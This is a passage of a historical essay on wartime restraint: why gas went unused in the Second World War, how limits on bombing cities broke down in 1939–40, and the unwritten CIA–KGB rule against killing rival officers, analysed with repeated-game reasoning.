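A week after the Normandy landings, Germany began attacking London with V-1 flying bombs. On July 6 Churchill asked his military chiefs for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He said he would use gas only if Britain's survival depended on it or it would shorten the war by a year. But he wanted a plan for drenching the cities of the Ruhr and many other German cities with gas, so that most of their people would need constant medical care.

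Churchill dismissed the moral objection to gas as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. He wrote that everyone had used gas in the previous war, when bombing open cities was regarded as forbidden, and that now everyone bombed cities. He was sure that only fear of retaliation had kept the Germans from gassing the Normandy beaches. He thought Britain now had the advantage and could probably deliver twenty tons of gas for every German ton.

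Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate about 900 square miles. At the end of July, the military chiefs nevertheless advised against using it. They expected gas to divert bombers from more effective raids without deciding the war, and they feared German retaliation against England and perhaps against prisoners of war. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

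The military chiefs opposed using gas mainly because they doubted it would be effective and feared retaliation. Their paper contained little that would have ruled gas out if it had seemed likely to end the war quickly.

### The American debate over the Pacific

In November 1943, more than 3,400 Americans were killed or wounded in four days of fighting for the Pacific island of Tarawa. General William Porter, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, then urged his superiors to use gas against the Japanese, who could not retaliate effectively because the Americans controlled the air. General Thomas Handy, of the army's Operations Division, refused because Germany might treat this as an excuse to use gas against the coming landings in France.

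So the danger of German retaliation protected Japanese soldiers from American gas. John Moon's article *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* argues that American gas policy reflected the alliance that controlled it, and Handy's answer illustrates this. In early 1945 General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, considered using gas in the invasion of Okinawa. He later said the main obstacle had been the British, who feared that Germany would retaliate against England.

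By mid-May 1945 Germany had surrendered and Roosevelt had died, removing two of the strongest restraints. Roosevelt hated gas, and his planners had assumed he would reject any proposal to use it first. General Joseph Stilwell recommended gas for the invasion of Japan, and General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use it at once. Marshall proposed it for the last pockets of resistance, arguing that it was no more inhumane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. In a June poll, 40% of Americans approved of using gas if it would reduce American casualties.

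Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, opposed using gas against Japan and reminded Marshall of Roosevelt's pledge. Planners calculated that they would need 1,139,000 gas bombs for the first month, but only 248,000 were in the Pacific, because commanders had not wanted to fill scarce shipping space with a weapon they might never use. American intelligence also overestimated Japan's remaining gas capability, and planners feared for civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea.

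The military chiefs never formally debated whether to use gas, and no record shows that Marshall raised it with Truman. On July 16 the United States tested an atomic bomb, and Japan surrendered a month later. The United States therefore refrained from using gas in the last three months of the war even though there was rather little to deter it. An American Heritage article suggests that Truman might have given in if the war had continued into the winter, which is plausible given the generals' enthusiasm for gas.

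### How a false belief strengthened German restraint

The Allies had no nerve agents and received no confirmed intelligence about the German ones until they captured tabun weapons in April 1945. Germany's leaders did not realize that their enemies could not match these weapons.

SIPRI describes several clues that misled the Germans. American publications had stopped mentioning insecticide research, a field closely related to nerve agents. The Americans were hiding their work on DDT, but the Germans concluded that the Americans had discovered nerve agents. The charcoal in captured Allied gas masks had been specially treated to stop hydrogen cyanide, but the Germans took this as a sign that the Allies were interested in some unknown class of gas. They also suspected the Soviet Union, because chemists in Kazan had long studied the family of compounds that includes nerve agents. One German process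 for making sarin even used a type of reaction named after a Kazan chemist.

SIPRI considers German overestimates of Allied gas an important reason Germany was deterred. But by 1944 the Allies could have caused a catastrophe in German cities with mustard gas and phosgene alone, so Germany would have had good reason to hold back even if it had known the truth. The false belief probably mattered because it undermined the best argument for using gas first, that Germany had a gas its enemies lacked.

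If German inspectors had toured the Allied depots in 1943, they would have learned that the Allies did not have nerve agents, as Germany had mistakenly believed, and the advocates of gas in Berlin would have had a stronger case. Better information about a rival can therefore undermine restraint by revealing that the rival is weak. But restraint that depends on such a mistake is fragile, because one good spy could end it by discovering the truth.

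American planners made a similar mistake about Japan. In July 1945 they still believed it capable of large-scale gas warfare, although it had by then withdrawn its gas from the Pacific and almost stopped making it. These exaggerated fears also led every side to build up stocks for a gas war that none of them wanted, and those stocks gave the others more to fear.

### Accidents, false alarms and small breaches

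A gas attack is easy to notice, but its victims may not know who ordered it, and other things can be mistaken for gas. In September 1939, mustard gas at a Polish roadblock near Jaslo injured fourteen German soldiers. Ochsner flew there with a commission, which confirmed the use of mustard gas but doubted that the Polish high command had ordered it. A single local attack made no military sense, and no reports of others followed. Germany used the incident for propaganda but did not begin a gas war over it.

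A more dangerous false alarm followed a British raid on Kassel in October 1943. The fires killed more than 5,000 people, many by carbon monoxide. Some bodies had turned such strange colours that the Germans at first assumed the British had dropped gas. They apparently began preparing to retaliate, and stopped only after German doctors examined the dead.

Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen* includes another near-breach in its account of wartime restraint. On December 2, 1943, more than 100 German bombers attacked Bari, an Italian port crowded with Allied ships. One of the ships, the American *John Harvey*, was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs so that the Allies could retaliate if Germany used gas. The ship blew up, and the mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water and drifted over the town in the smoke. Doctors who didn't know about the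 cargo left sailors in their soaked clothes for hours. By the usual count, 628 military patients suffered from mustard gas and 83 of them had died by the end of the month, but nobody made a reliable count of civilian casualties.

The Allies could have concluded that the German bombers had dropped gas, and the Germans could have taken the cargo as proof that the Allies were about to use gas. An American medical investigation traced the gas to the Allies' own bombs, and neither side retaliated. The Allies had kept the cargo secret from the Germans, so the doctors did not know about it either, and some of their patients died as a result.

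A similar accident reportedly happened after the Allied landings at Anzio in January 1944. A German shell hit a store of Allied gas, a cloud drifted towards the German lines, and the Allied commander sent word to his German counterpart that the release was unintentional. His message was much like the apology that the German soldier shouted across the trenches in the First World War.

There were also real breaches. Japanese soldiers in a desperate position threw hydrogen cyanide grenades at Americans on Guadalcanal in January 1943. According to a Soviet account, in May 1942 German forces pumped gas into quarries in the Crimea where soldiers and civilians were sheltering. The account reports more than 3,000 bodies. Ochsner maintained that German orders specifically prohibited such attacks.

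None of these incidents started a general gas war. Schelling saw "no gas" as a clear limit because a single shell would break it, but in practice governments tolerated local breaches that did not seem to reflect a change of policy. Japan was even prepared to overlook small-scale Allied use. Like the more forgiving players in the laboratory, these governments did not abandon restraint at the first sign of a breach, but they could often investigate before deciding how to respond, which the players could not.

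They also gave up some military advantage to guard against breaches by their own side. Germany kept its gas inside its borders so that no local commander could use it without permission, although this would have delayed retaliation. According to a former Soviet chemical officer, the Red Army at first denied its chemical units even smoke, in case the Germans claimed it was gas.

### Weighing the four explanations

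These precautions, Handy's refusal after Tarawa and German conduct in Normandy are all good evidence that governments feared retaliation. But that fear explains less about the early years. Until about mid-1943, Germany was better placed than its enemies to gas cities from the air, and its armies held back mainly because gas would have slowed them down. SIPRI concludes that the fear was strong but that "there was little for it to constrain". In the repeated game, the temptation payoff T was at most slightly above the reward R for most of the war, so a modest threat was enough to deter the use of gas.

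The gains were small partly because gas was an awkward weapon. A slight change in the weather could multiply the amount needed by ten or twenty, and an enemy with good masks would suffer much less. Admiral Ernest King, the American naval chief, thought that no gas was as effective as high explosive, pound for pound. *Why Not Poison?*, a review of Frederic Brown's book on the subject, adds that the United States did not have enough shipping even for its conventional weapons.

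The armies' unreadiness for gas warfare was partly a choice, since they had had twenty years since the First World War to prepare. According to SIPRI, Brown's *Chemical Warfare* (1968), a study of American policy from 1919 to 1945, concluded that the military's failure to accept gas as a normal weapon was a more important restraint than fear of retaliation. Professional officers found gas troublesome because it went wherever the wind took it, and indecisive because soldiers could protect themselves, according to The New York Review of Books. A German chemical warfare expert recalled that most generals neither understood gas nor tried to.

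This dislike helps explain why so few depots were full in 1940 and why the bombs were not in the Pacific in 1945, but it poorly explains what commanders did in an emergency. Dill wanted gas when he expected an invasion, and Marshall, Stilwell and MacArthur wanted it when they expected to lose thousands of men.

In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that the other explanations rest on a moral taboo. They accept that governments feared retaliation with gas, but argue that governments feared it more than firebombing, which they carried out and which also killed large numbers of civilians, because decades of legal and moral condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons. This condemnation made using gas a political decision of the highest importance and kept armies from adopting it routinely. Without the taboo, they argue, gas might well have become an ordinary weapon.

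Roosevelt is probably the best evidence for Price and Tannenwald's view. His hatred of gas did not come from any enemy threat, and because it was known, proposals to use gas did not reach him. Price and Tannenwald also point out that the United States did not use gas on the Pacific islands, where they see no threat of retaliation. This example is weaker, because American planners feared German retaliation in Europe until May 1945 and still feared Japanese retaliation afterwards, though the threat may have been exaggerated.

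The taboo explanation is also hard to test. If the taboo accounts for both deterrence and unreadiness, almost any evidence for those two becomes evidence for the taboo. The debates of 1940, 1944 and 1945 suggest that the taboo had a more limited role. Moral condemnation helped to keep stocks low and made the use of gas a decision for heads of government. But when the decision arose, Churchill and several senior generals were willing to set the condemnation aside. In Normandy, where Germany had gas ready and a great deal to gain from using it, the threat to German cities seems to have been decisive.

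### Ethiopia and China, where the victims could not reply

Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, but it used gas when it invaded Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas. From December 1935 Italian aircraft dropped tear gas and mustard gas bombs, and then sprayed mustard gas over soldiers, villages and pastures. By March 1936 some ambulance units were treating a hundred or more gas cases a day. Soviet writers estimated that gas caused 15,000 of the Ethiopian army's casualties, out of about 50,000 in total. Italy first denied the attacks, then argued that the Protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for other illegal acts, such as the torture of prisoners.

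Japan began making gas secretly in 1929, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. Its army used irritant gases on a large scale in China from the late 1930s, and probably mustard gas and other lethal agents, although Japanese officers later denied this. After fighting near Ichang in October 1941, the Chinese reported 1,600 gas casualties, 600 of them fatal. Their soldiers had fought without masks, barefoot or in straw sandals.

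Japan offers the closest comparison because its army's use of gas depended on the enemy. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) reports that Emperor Hirohito approved a request to authorize gas in southern China in July 1940. When Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina a year later, the army chief of staff expressly prohibited it, presumably because Western countries could retaliate. After going to war with the United States, Japan continued to use gas in China but, apart from a few local incidents, did not use it against Americans.

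Germany murdered prisoners in its concentration camps with carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide while its armies largely refrained from using gas at the front. The murders show that Hitler had no general objection to killing people with gas, although some historians attribute the restraint at the front to his having been gassed in 1918. A small group in the United States urged Roosevelt to threaten to use gas against Germany unless the killing stopped. The American military chiefs replied that the matter was outside their responsibility.

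These cases show that neither a signature on the Protocol nor moral condemnation was enough to protect people who could not retaliate, but they do not establish that the threat of retaliation alone explains why gas was not used elsewhere. Enemies who could retaliate usually also had gas masks, which would have made gas less effective against them. An army concerned only with effectiveness would therefore have used gas against the Ethiopians and the Chinese but not the Americans, as would an army deterred by retaliation. The Indochina order does little to distinguish the two motives, because the Japanese met no serious resistance there and gave up little by banning gas. Contempt for the victims may also have played a part.

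Price and Tannenwald list several wars, including those in Korea and Algeria, in which one side refrained from using gas even though its enemy could not retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation cannot explain all of these cases, so they are stronger evidence for the taboo than anything that happened between the main powers from 1939 to 1945.

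## How limits on bombing cities broke down in 1939 and 1940

The governments that kept their gas in depots until 1945 also promised at the start of the war not to bomb civilians. Fear of retaliation motivated both limits, but the limit on bombing lasted only about a year. Bombing killed around 600,000 European civilians during the war, according to the historian Richard Overy.

### Roosevelt's appeal and the orders that followed

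On September 1, 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt asked every government that might enter the war to declare publicly that it would not bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, on the understanding that its opponents would follow the same rule. France answered within hours. In the text that Bullitt, the American ambassador, cabled to Washington, the French government said its commanders had orders to bomb only "strictly military objectives", and that it would be free to act differently if the enemy did not observe the same limit. Britain joined France in a similar declaration.

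Hitler endorsed the appeal in a reply recorded in *War and Civilians German Declarations* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. He announced that his air force had orders to attack only military objectives, and called it self-evident that this depended on opposing air forces doing the same. So within days, each side had publicly made its restraint depend on the other's, without negotiation.

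However, the terms were loose. Roosevelt's wording protected undefended cities as a whole, whereas the replies allowed raids on factories or railway yards inside them. Nobody defined a military objective. It was also unclear where the limit applied. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether Hitler's promise covered Poland, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, replied only that he saw nothing in the wording to exclude it.

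Each air force then received orders stricter than the public promise. Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that would attack Germany, was allowed to attack the German fleet and drop leaflets on German towns. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, explains that it was hard to define a military target on land and just as hard to avoid hitting anything else. The German air fleets in the west had orders to let Britain and France start the air war, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*. Germany's air force regulations rejected attacks on cities to terrorize people, but *Airpower in 20th Century* notes that they permitted such attacks in retaliation.

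### Why Warsaw did not end British restraint

German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on the first day of the invasion, according to a government answer in Hansard (1943). Roosevelt (1939), in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, wrote on September 18 that the raids on open towns had deeply shocked him. The German high command already had a justification, which Kirk, the American chargé d'affaires in Berlin, passed on to Washington. It said the Polish authorities had turned their towns into war zones by calling on townspeople to fight, and it blamed the Polish government for the consequences.

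Heavy artillery fire and bombing forced Warsaw to surrender on September 27. Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, a study of escalation for the US Air Force, doubts that the bombing was necessary, since the defenders were cut off and running out of supplies, but Hitler was in a hurry to move his forces west. Sallagar also cites Asher Lee, a wartime British intelligence officer, who believed that the German air force had attacked only military objectives in Poland and that the civilian deaths were an unavoidable by-product. Lee formed this view later, and in 1939 most people in Britain and France thought the raids were deliberate terror.

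Some senior British officers thought the raids on Poland had released Britain from its promise. One of them, Air Commodore John Slessor, the RAF's director of plans, suggested on September 7 that Britain might gain by attacking power stations and oil plants in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, while the Germans were busy in the east. The government decided against it. Germany had many more bombers, and Bomber Command needed to take crews and aircraft from its front-line squadrons to train new crews. Heavy losses in 1939 could have ruined the force Britain hoped to have in 1941. Ministers also wanted the sympathy of neutral countries, above all the United States, and the French feared for their own cities and factories.

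Webster and Frankland conclude that Britain held back as much from expediency as from morality. Britain expected to gain more from bombing as its force grew, so it had good reason to keep the limit in 1939 but much less later. This differs from the simple repeated game, where the payoffs never change.

British planners had already decided when to end their restraint. In October 1939 the War Cabinet approved a paper for the French generals that proposed holding back until German operations looked likely to be decisive. Bomber Command would then attack the Ruhr in daylight with its full strength. Because the raids would certainly kill women and children, the paper proposed waiting for a German action that would justify them, such as unrestricted bombing of France or Britain, or heavy civilian casualties in an invasion of Belgium. Slessor worried that waiting for this would make Britain miss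 the best moment to attack. The French disliked the plan. General Maurice Gamelin, their supreme commander, wanted as little bombing as possible, and wanted the bombers to attack German troops and airfields.

### A limit that crews could not keep at night

British planners had assumed their bombers could fly to the Ruhr by day. On December 14 and 18, German fighters attacked two small formations of British bombers over the North Sea and shot down about half the aircraft. In January Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, the head of Bomber Command, warned that he might lose half the force in a daylight attack on the Ruhr, and he began to prepare his crews for night flying. Flying at night helped the bombers avoid fighters but made it hard for the crews to see their targets.

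An early exchange of raids showed how serious this problem was. On March 16, 1940, German aircraft attacked British warships at Scapa Flow in Scotland, and some of their bombs fell on land and killed a civilian. Three nights later the RAF sent fifty bombers to attack a seaplane base on the German island of Sylt. This was close to retaliation in kind, and planners chose the base because no civilians lived near it. Forty-one crews reported bombing it, but reconnaissance photographs showed no damage.

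New orders in April listed oil plants, coking plants and gasworks, along with any other "self-illuminating" targets. These glowed in the dark, so crews could find them, but many stood next to workers' housing. In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant who analysed photographs taken during raids, found that only one in three of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it, and only one in ten over the Ruhr.

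A limit of "military objectives only" therefore had the weakness that Schelling saw in a rule of "some gas". People on the ground could see a wrecked street but not what the bomber crew had aimed at. In the repeated game, p was high because a deliberate raid on houses would almost certainly leave visible signs, but f was nearly as high because a raid on a gasworks could leave the same signs. Retaliating for every wrecked street would have meant punishing many honest attempts to keep the limit.

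### Freiburg

On May 10, 1940, Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. That afternoon a few German bombers headed for a French airfield near Dijon got lost in cloud and bombed the German city of Freiburg, which the crews mistook for a French town. They killed 57 people, including 22 children.

The German government blamed the Allies and announced that for every further raid on German civilians it would send five times as many aircraft against a British or French town. The Allies knew they had not bombed Freiburg, so the accusation looked to them like a pretext for raids on their cities. On the same day, the British government declared that it would take whatever action it considered appropriate if Germany bombed civilians in Britain, France or any country Britain was helping.

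Neither side bombed a city because of Freiburg, but the incident shows that a false alarm can do damage even when the side raising it could discover the truth. An investigation ended the later false alarm about gas at Kassel, but after Freiburg the German government found the accusation useful and kept repeating it. It was not until 1956 that the historian Anton Hoch established in detail that the aircraft had been German.

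### Rotterdam and the decision to bomb the Ruhr

Hitler had forbidden his air force to bomb industrial sites in the Low Countries, or targets where an attack would greatly endanger civilians. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, he did not want to justify British raids on Germany, and he wanted to use the factories himself. Hull, the American secretary of state, forwarded an appeal in which Roosevelt asked Hitler to spare Brussels, still relying on Hitler's promise of the previous September.

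The Dutch garrison at Rotterdam was holding up the German advance. On May 14 the German commander threatened to destroy the city unless it surrendered, and negotiations had begun when the bombers arrived. Some crews saw signal flares and turned back, but more than fifty aircraft bombed the centre, and the fires spread. Nearly 1,000 civilians died. The German command justified the bombing as support for troops attacking a defended city, the same argument it had made about Warsaw. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead and called the bombing terror.

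The next day the British War Cabinet authorized raids east of the Rhine, and that night 99 bombers set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr. According to Sallagar, the Cabinet also loosened the definition of a permitted target. The government had promised in September to attack only military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word", but now a target needed only to be as closely related as possible to a purely military establishment, which could include almost any factory or railway.

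Most of the evidence suggests that Britain decided to bomb the Ruhr mainly for reasons other than the bombing of Rotterdam. On April 23 the British and French governments had agreed that Bomber Command would attack railway yards and oil plants in the Ruhr if Germany invaded the Low Countries, whether or not it bombed any cities there. British bombers had already attacked roads and railways around the German town of Mönchengladbach on the night of May 11, killing four people. *Airpower in 20th Century* argues that Britain's worsening military position triggered the decision. It cites the German occupation of the Channel coast, but German tanks did not reach the Channel until May 20. The German breakthrough at Sedan in France, which had just happened, fits the dates better. The bombing of Rotterdam probably made the decision easier to take and to defend.

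Britain now had less to gain from holding back. As late as April 28, Air Marshal Richard Peirse, the deputy head of the air force, thought it foolish to provoke the Germans needlessly, because they could drop four times as many bombs as Britain could. By mid-May, it looked as though Germany might defeat France within weeks and then bomb Britain from much closer bases. Restraint could no longer gain Britain much time, and bombing the Ruhr was one of the few ways left to hurt Germany directly.

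Germany did not retaliate in kind for more than three months. A directive of May 24 allowed its air force to attack the British homeland and mentioned reprisals for the raids on the Ruhr, but the air force was busy in France, and after the French surrender Hitler hoped that Britain would make peace. The British raids did too little damage to compel him to retaliate. British crews bombed German towns almost every night that summer, usually while looking for other targets.

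### London, Berlin and the Blitz

In August 1940 the German air force attacked British airfields, ports and aircraft factories to prepare for an invasion. Hitler kept London off the list of targets and reserved for himself any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal. On the night of August 24, German crews bombed London, apparently by mistake.

Churchill had Berlin bombed the next night. British crews had orders to attack industrial targets, but thick cloud covered the city and many of their bombs fell in open country. They returned several times over the next ten days. British leaders could not know that the bombs on London were an error, and they had little desire to find out. The Germans saw bombs falling at random on their capital and concluded that the British were trying to kill civilians.

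On September 4 Hitler told a crowd in Berlin that he would wipe out British cities. On September 7 about 350 German bombers attacked London's docks and the crowded districts around them, killing more than 400 people. Hitler did not abandon every limit at once. On September 14 he turned down a request from the air force's chief of staff to attack residential areas, because he wanted to keep that threat in reserve, but this limit did little to protect the people living beside the docks. The bombing campaign, which the British call the Blitz, killed more than 40,000 people by May 1941.

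Sallagar considers the Berlin raids an excuse for the assault on London. In his account, Hitler did not expect an invasion to succeed against the British navy and an undefeated air force. He had repeatedly postponed it and risked ridicule if he cancelled it. Destroying London would distract attention from the invasion and might force Britain to make peace without one. German air commanders also expected the British to commit their last fighters to defend the capital. Hitler had refrained from bombing British cities until he lost hope of getting a settlement more easily.

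### Was it a spiral of reprisals?

In a 1963 article, *Bargaining and Bombing during World War II in Europe*, the American political scientist George Quester interpreted these events as bargaining, in which each side used its raids and public statements to show the other what it would tolerate. Germany was winning on land and had more to lose than to gain from an exchange of raids on cities. But by late August, German attacks were wearing down the airfields that Britain's fighters depended on. If the two sides began bombing each other's capitals, the German bombers would leave the airfields alone. Quester therefore saw the raids on Berlin partly as a British attempt to end a limit that had come to favour Germany.

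The attack on London took pressure off the airfields, and Churchill later wrote that the change of target had come as a relief. But this does not show that he planned this result. He also had simpler reasons to bomb Berlin, such as public anger and the need to show that Britain could still hit back.

Overy gives less weight to reprisals in *The Bombing War* (2013), arguing that each air force followed its own plans and used the other side's raids as a justification. He argues that Britain began bombing Germany because of the crisis in France and because the RAF had long planned to do so, and that Churchill's new government was more willing than Neville Chamberlain's to allow it. He treats the attack on London as a stage in German preparations for the invasion, although Hitler presented the attack to the public as revenge.

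The two accounts disagree most about whether Germany would have attacked London in September if the RAF had not bombed Berlin. Sallagar thinks the escalation would have happened anyway, and the invasion plans support his view. But Hitler had personally protected London until then, and he changed his mind after the raids on Berlin. The timing alone cannot settle the question, because the planned invasion date was approaching in the same weeks.

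Quester's account better explains the months when the limit held. From September 1939 to May 1940, both governments refused requests from their own air forces to attack industry, and both cited the risk of retaliation as a reason. Overy's account seems to explain the breakdown better, because Britain abandoned the limit in response to a land invasion, and Germany made no comparable reply to British raids for months.

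The two sides also meant different things by a reprisal. Sallagar observes that the British expected a reprisal to match the original attack and assumed that the Germans did too. Hitler used any British raid as grounds for an attack many times larger, and called it a reprisal. In 1940 neither government proposed a point at which reprisals would stop, and by November 1941 Bomber Command had moved from targeting individual factories to targeting whole towns. Webster and Frankland trace this change to the failure of night precision bombing and to ministers who wanted Germany bombed as heavily as it had bombed Britain.

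### Legro's comparison of bombing, submarines and gas

The reprisals don't explain why some limits on weapons survived provocations and others did not. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro, 1995) tests three explanations by comparing how Britain and Germany treated city bombing, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and gas. If the balance of power determines restraint, a country will keep limits that help it militarily and break those that don't. If law determines restraint, the clearest and best-established rules should last longest. Legro's own explanation is organizational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that sees a weapon as central to its way of war will plan for it, buy equipment for it and press its government to use it.

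| | Legal rule in 1939 | What happened | Culture of the services, according to Legro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Submarine attacks on merchant ships** | A detailed treaty that both countries had accepted | Germany began dropping the limit within weeks, Britain in April 1940 | The German navy valued submarine raids on trade; the British navy put its faith in battleships |
| **City bombing** | Draft rules that no government had ratified | The limit held for eight months, and Britain began the first sustained campaign | The RAF believed in bombing the enemy's homeland; the German air force mainly supported the army |
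| **Gas** | A treaty against its use, without inspectors | The limit held | Neither army wanted gas |

Legal rules are a poor predictor of these results. The submarine rules were the most precise of the three. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Hitler at first ordered his navy to obey because he still hoped Britain and France would accept the conquest of Poland. On September 3, 1939, a German submarine commander mistook the British liner *Athenia* for an armed warship and sank it, killing more than 100 people. The British navy concluded that Germany had begun unrestricted submarine warfare. Hitler tightened his orders, but his naval commanders pressed him to relax them, and on September 23 he began to lift the restrictions.

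The balance of power explains these events somewhat better, but it also does not fit their order well. Germany had the stronger bomber force in 1940, yet Britain was the first to begin a sustained campaign against the other's industry. Germany pushed for unrestricted submarine warfare when it had fewer than thirty submarines able to operate in the Atlantic. The British navy was slow to relax its own rules even against ships carrying iron ore to Germany, though submarine attacks on them could have done Germany real harm.

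Legro's theory could also explain why some accidents mattered and others did not. According to an anonymous Wikisum summary of his 1994 article, a military service will seize on an accident that helps justify the kind of war it wants to fight. The German navy used the quarrel over armed merchant ships to argue for fewer restrictions. The German army did not want a gas war and did not use the mustard gas incident in Poland to argue for one.

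The RAF's record does not fully fit this explanation. No service believed more firmly in bombing the enemy's homeland, but from January to April 1940 its commanders were among those who advised waiting, because they feared heavy losses and German retaliation. German air force commanders wanted to attack British industry in 1939, although their service supposedly cared mainly about supporting the army, and Hitler stopped them. Legro can answer that the RAF doubted only the timing, which fits its plans. Still, the balance of power seems to have determined *when* Britain dropped the limit.

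Culture is also hard to separate from equipment. Germany's bombers in 1939 could barely attack Britain from German bases, so its air force would have had to hold back whatever its officers believed. Legro would reply that a service buys equipment that suits its beliefs, which is partly true, but geography and money mattered too. Inferring a service's culture from what it did in the war also risks circular reasoning. Legro tried to avoid this by relying on pre-war doctrine, exercises and plans, but his sample of two countries and three weapons is small.

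Politicians made the final decisions in all these cases, and they sometimes disagreed with the services. Churchill's proposal to use gas in July 1944 is strong evidence for Legro, because the military chiefs opposed it, explained why, and prevailed. City bombing is less favourable to him, since ministers pressed for heavier attacks on German towns while the air staff still preferred oil plants. However, the RAF had already prepared the aircraft, crews and target lists for such attacks, so Bomber Command could begin the same night ministers asked for them.

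## Unwritten rules between rival intelligence services

During the Cold War, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its Soviet rival, the KGB, could ask each other privately whether a hostile act was deliberate. The British government had no such channel to Germany when bombs fell on London in August 1940. Former officers say that the CIA and the KGB also kept an unwritten rule against killing each other's people. If so, restraint lasted for decades between organizations whose work was secrecy and deception. But the evidence for this rule is much thinner than the evidence on gas or bombing.

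### Who attests to the rule

Most of the evidence comes from former officers. In Masters and Devine's interview *Are Cold War Spy-Craft Norms Fading?*, the CIA veteran Jack Devine describes a "gentlemen's agreement", dating from roughly Stalin's time, that the services would not attack each other physically. He knew of no Soviet or Russian assassination of CIA personnel. *Psst* (1988), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, called the murder or kidnapping of rival officers "simply unknown". The newspaper's later editorial *Honor Among Spies* described a broader rule that neither side would kill the other's spies or put them on trial.

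Parts of these accounts plainly overstate the restraint. Devine's version of the rules also barred the two countries from meddling in each other's internal politics, yet in the 1980s the KGB spread a story that the US Army had created AIDS, and the CIA smuggled banned books into the Soviet Union. Despite the supposed rule against trials, an American court sentenced the Soviet spy Rudolf Abel to thirty years in 1957, and a Soviet court sentenced the CIA pilot Francis Gary Powers to ten years in 1960. Neither man had diplomatic immunity. Officers who had it went home instead of to prison, but written law is enough to explain that, since the Vienna Convention of 1961 allows governments to expel diplomats but not to arrest them. An unwritten rule would have mattered mainly for violence that a service could carry out in secret, often in a third country.

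The witnesses also survived the Cold War and have reason to remember their profession as honourable. A service that had killed a rival officer would be unlikely to announce it, and the death might look like an accident or a robbery. A retired CIA official quoted in The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels* recalled that a Soviet officer had been killed in Peru, and that the Soviets "thought we had been too aggressive". He did not say who was responsible, but at least one death therefore looked to the Soviets like a possible breach.

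A better-documented death involved military intelligence. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer allowed to observe Soviet forces there under a 1947 agreement. Soviet officers had the same right in West Germany, so the Americans could easily have retaliated in kind. They called the shooting murder but responded by expelling a Soviet military attaché. That is some evidence of restraint after a killing, though the sentry may have acted without orders.

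### Whom the rule left out

The rule did not protect agents, the people a service recruits from the other side. In 1985 the KGB caught Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer who had given the CIA details of Soviet military technology. According to *Two Tales of Dangled Double Agents*, KGB officers seized the American courier who came to check one of Tolkachev's hiding places, then expelled him because he had diplomatic immunity. The Soviet authorities executed Tolkachev the next year. They also executed KGB officers who had spied for the Americans, so the rule did not protect intelligence officers who changed sides.

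Agents were no safer after the Soviet Union collapsed, though American courts imprisoned them instead of executing them. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, pardoned a former CIA agent whom the security service had arrested in 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Timing Is Everything for Ex-Spy* reports that former officers on both sides thought the pardon might be Moscow's way of suggesting that it was time to forget old cases. But the United States kept prosecuting people who had spied for the Soviet bloc.

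Defectors were in danger too. In 1964 the CIA compiled a summary of KGB assassinations and kidnappings, and the FBI official William Sullivan suspected that the KGB had killed defectors on American soil. The Memory Hole, a newsletter, describes both but offers no proof that Sullivan was right.

The payoffs could explain why officers were safer than agents. Executing an agent frightened others who might have spied, and the CIA could not retaliate in kind because the equivalent people within its reach were Americans who had spied for Moscow. Killing a CIA officer would have gained the KGB very little. The CIA would have sent a replacement whom the KGB would have had to identify, whereas a known officer could lead it to his agents. The temptation payoff T may well have been lower than the reward R, as Gelman argued it was for soldiers in the trenches. If so, the rule, like the trench truces,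 is weak evidence for reciprocity.

### What could sustain the rule

A service tempted to break the rules had good reason to expect retaliation. Each side had officers in the other's capital and in many other cities, and each knew who many of its opponents were. Careers were long, so the same people met repeatedly across postings. These are the conditions of a repeated game with a high discount factor (δ), in which players give future rounds a lot of weight.

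Some officers showed more restraint than their services wanted. Jack Platt of the CIA and Gennadiy Vasilenko of the KGB were each trying to recruit the other when they became friends and agreed to stop, according to War History Online. Vasilenko eventually stopped reporting their meetings, although the KGB required him to. Their superiors could not tell whether the two were really trying to recruit each other, just as the generals behind the trenches could not tell whether their men were really fighting.

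Superiors could also impose restraint. Devine says that Soviet leaders cancelled many of the KGB's most lethal plans. They might have done so because they feared American retaliation, but they might equally have feared scandal or war.

The weak point was attribution. A dead officer is easy to notice, but several groups may have wanted him dead, so the false alarm rate f could be high.

### The Gavrilov channel

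In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens. A Greek group called November 17 claimed the killing, but the next year CIA director William Colby sent officers to Vienna to find out whether the KGB had been involved. The Americans made clear that they would not tolerate such an attack. This angered the senior KGB officer present, but one of The Moscow Times' sources said the Soviet service "remembered the representation". After kidnappers seized William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut, in 1984, the two services met again in Vienna, and the Americans found no evidence of Soviet involvement.

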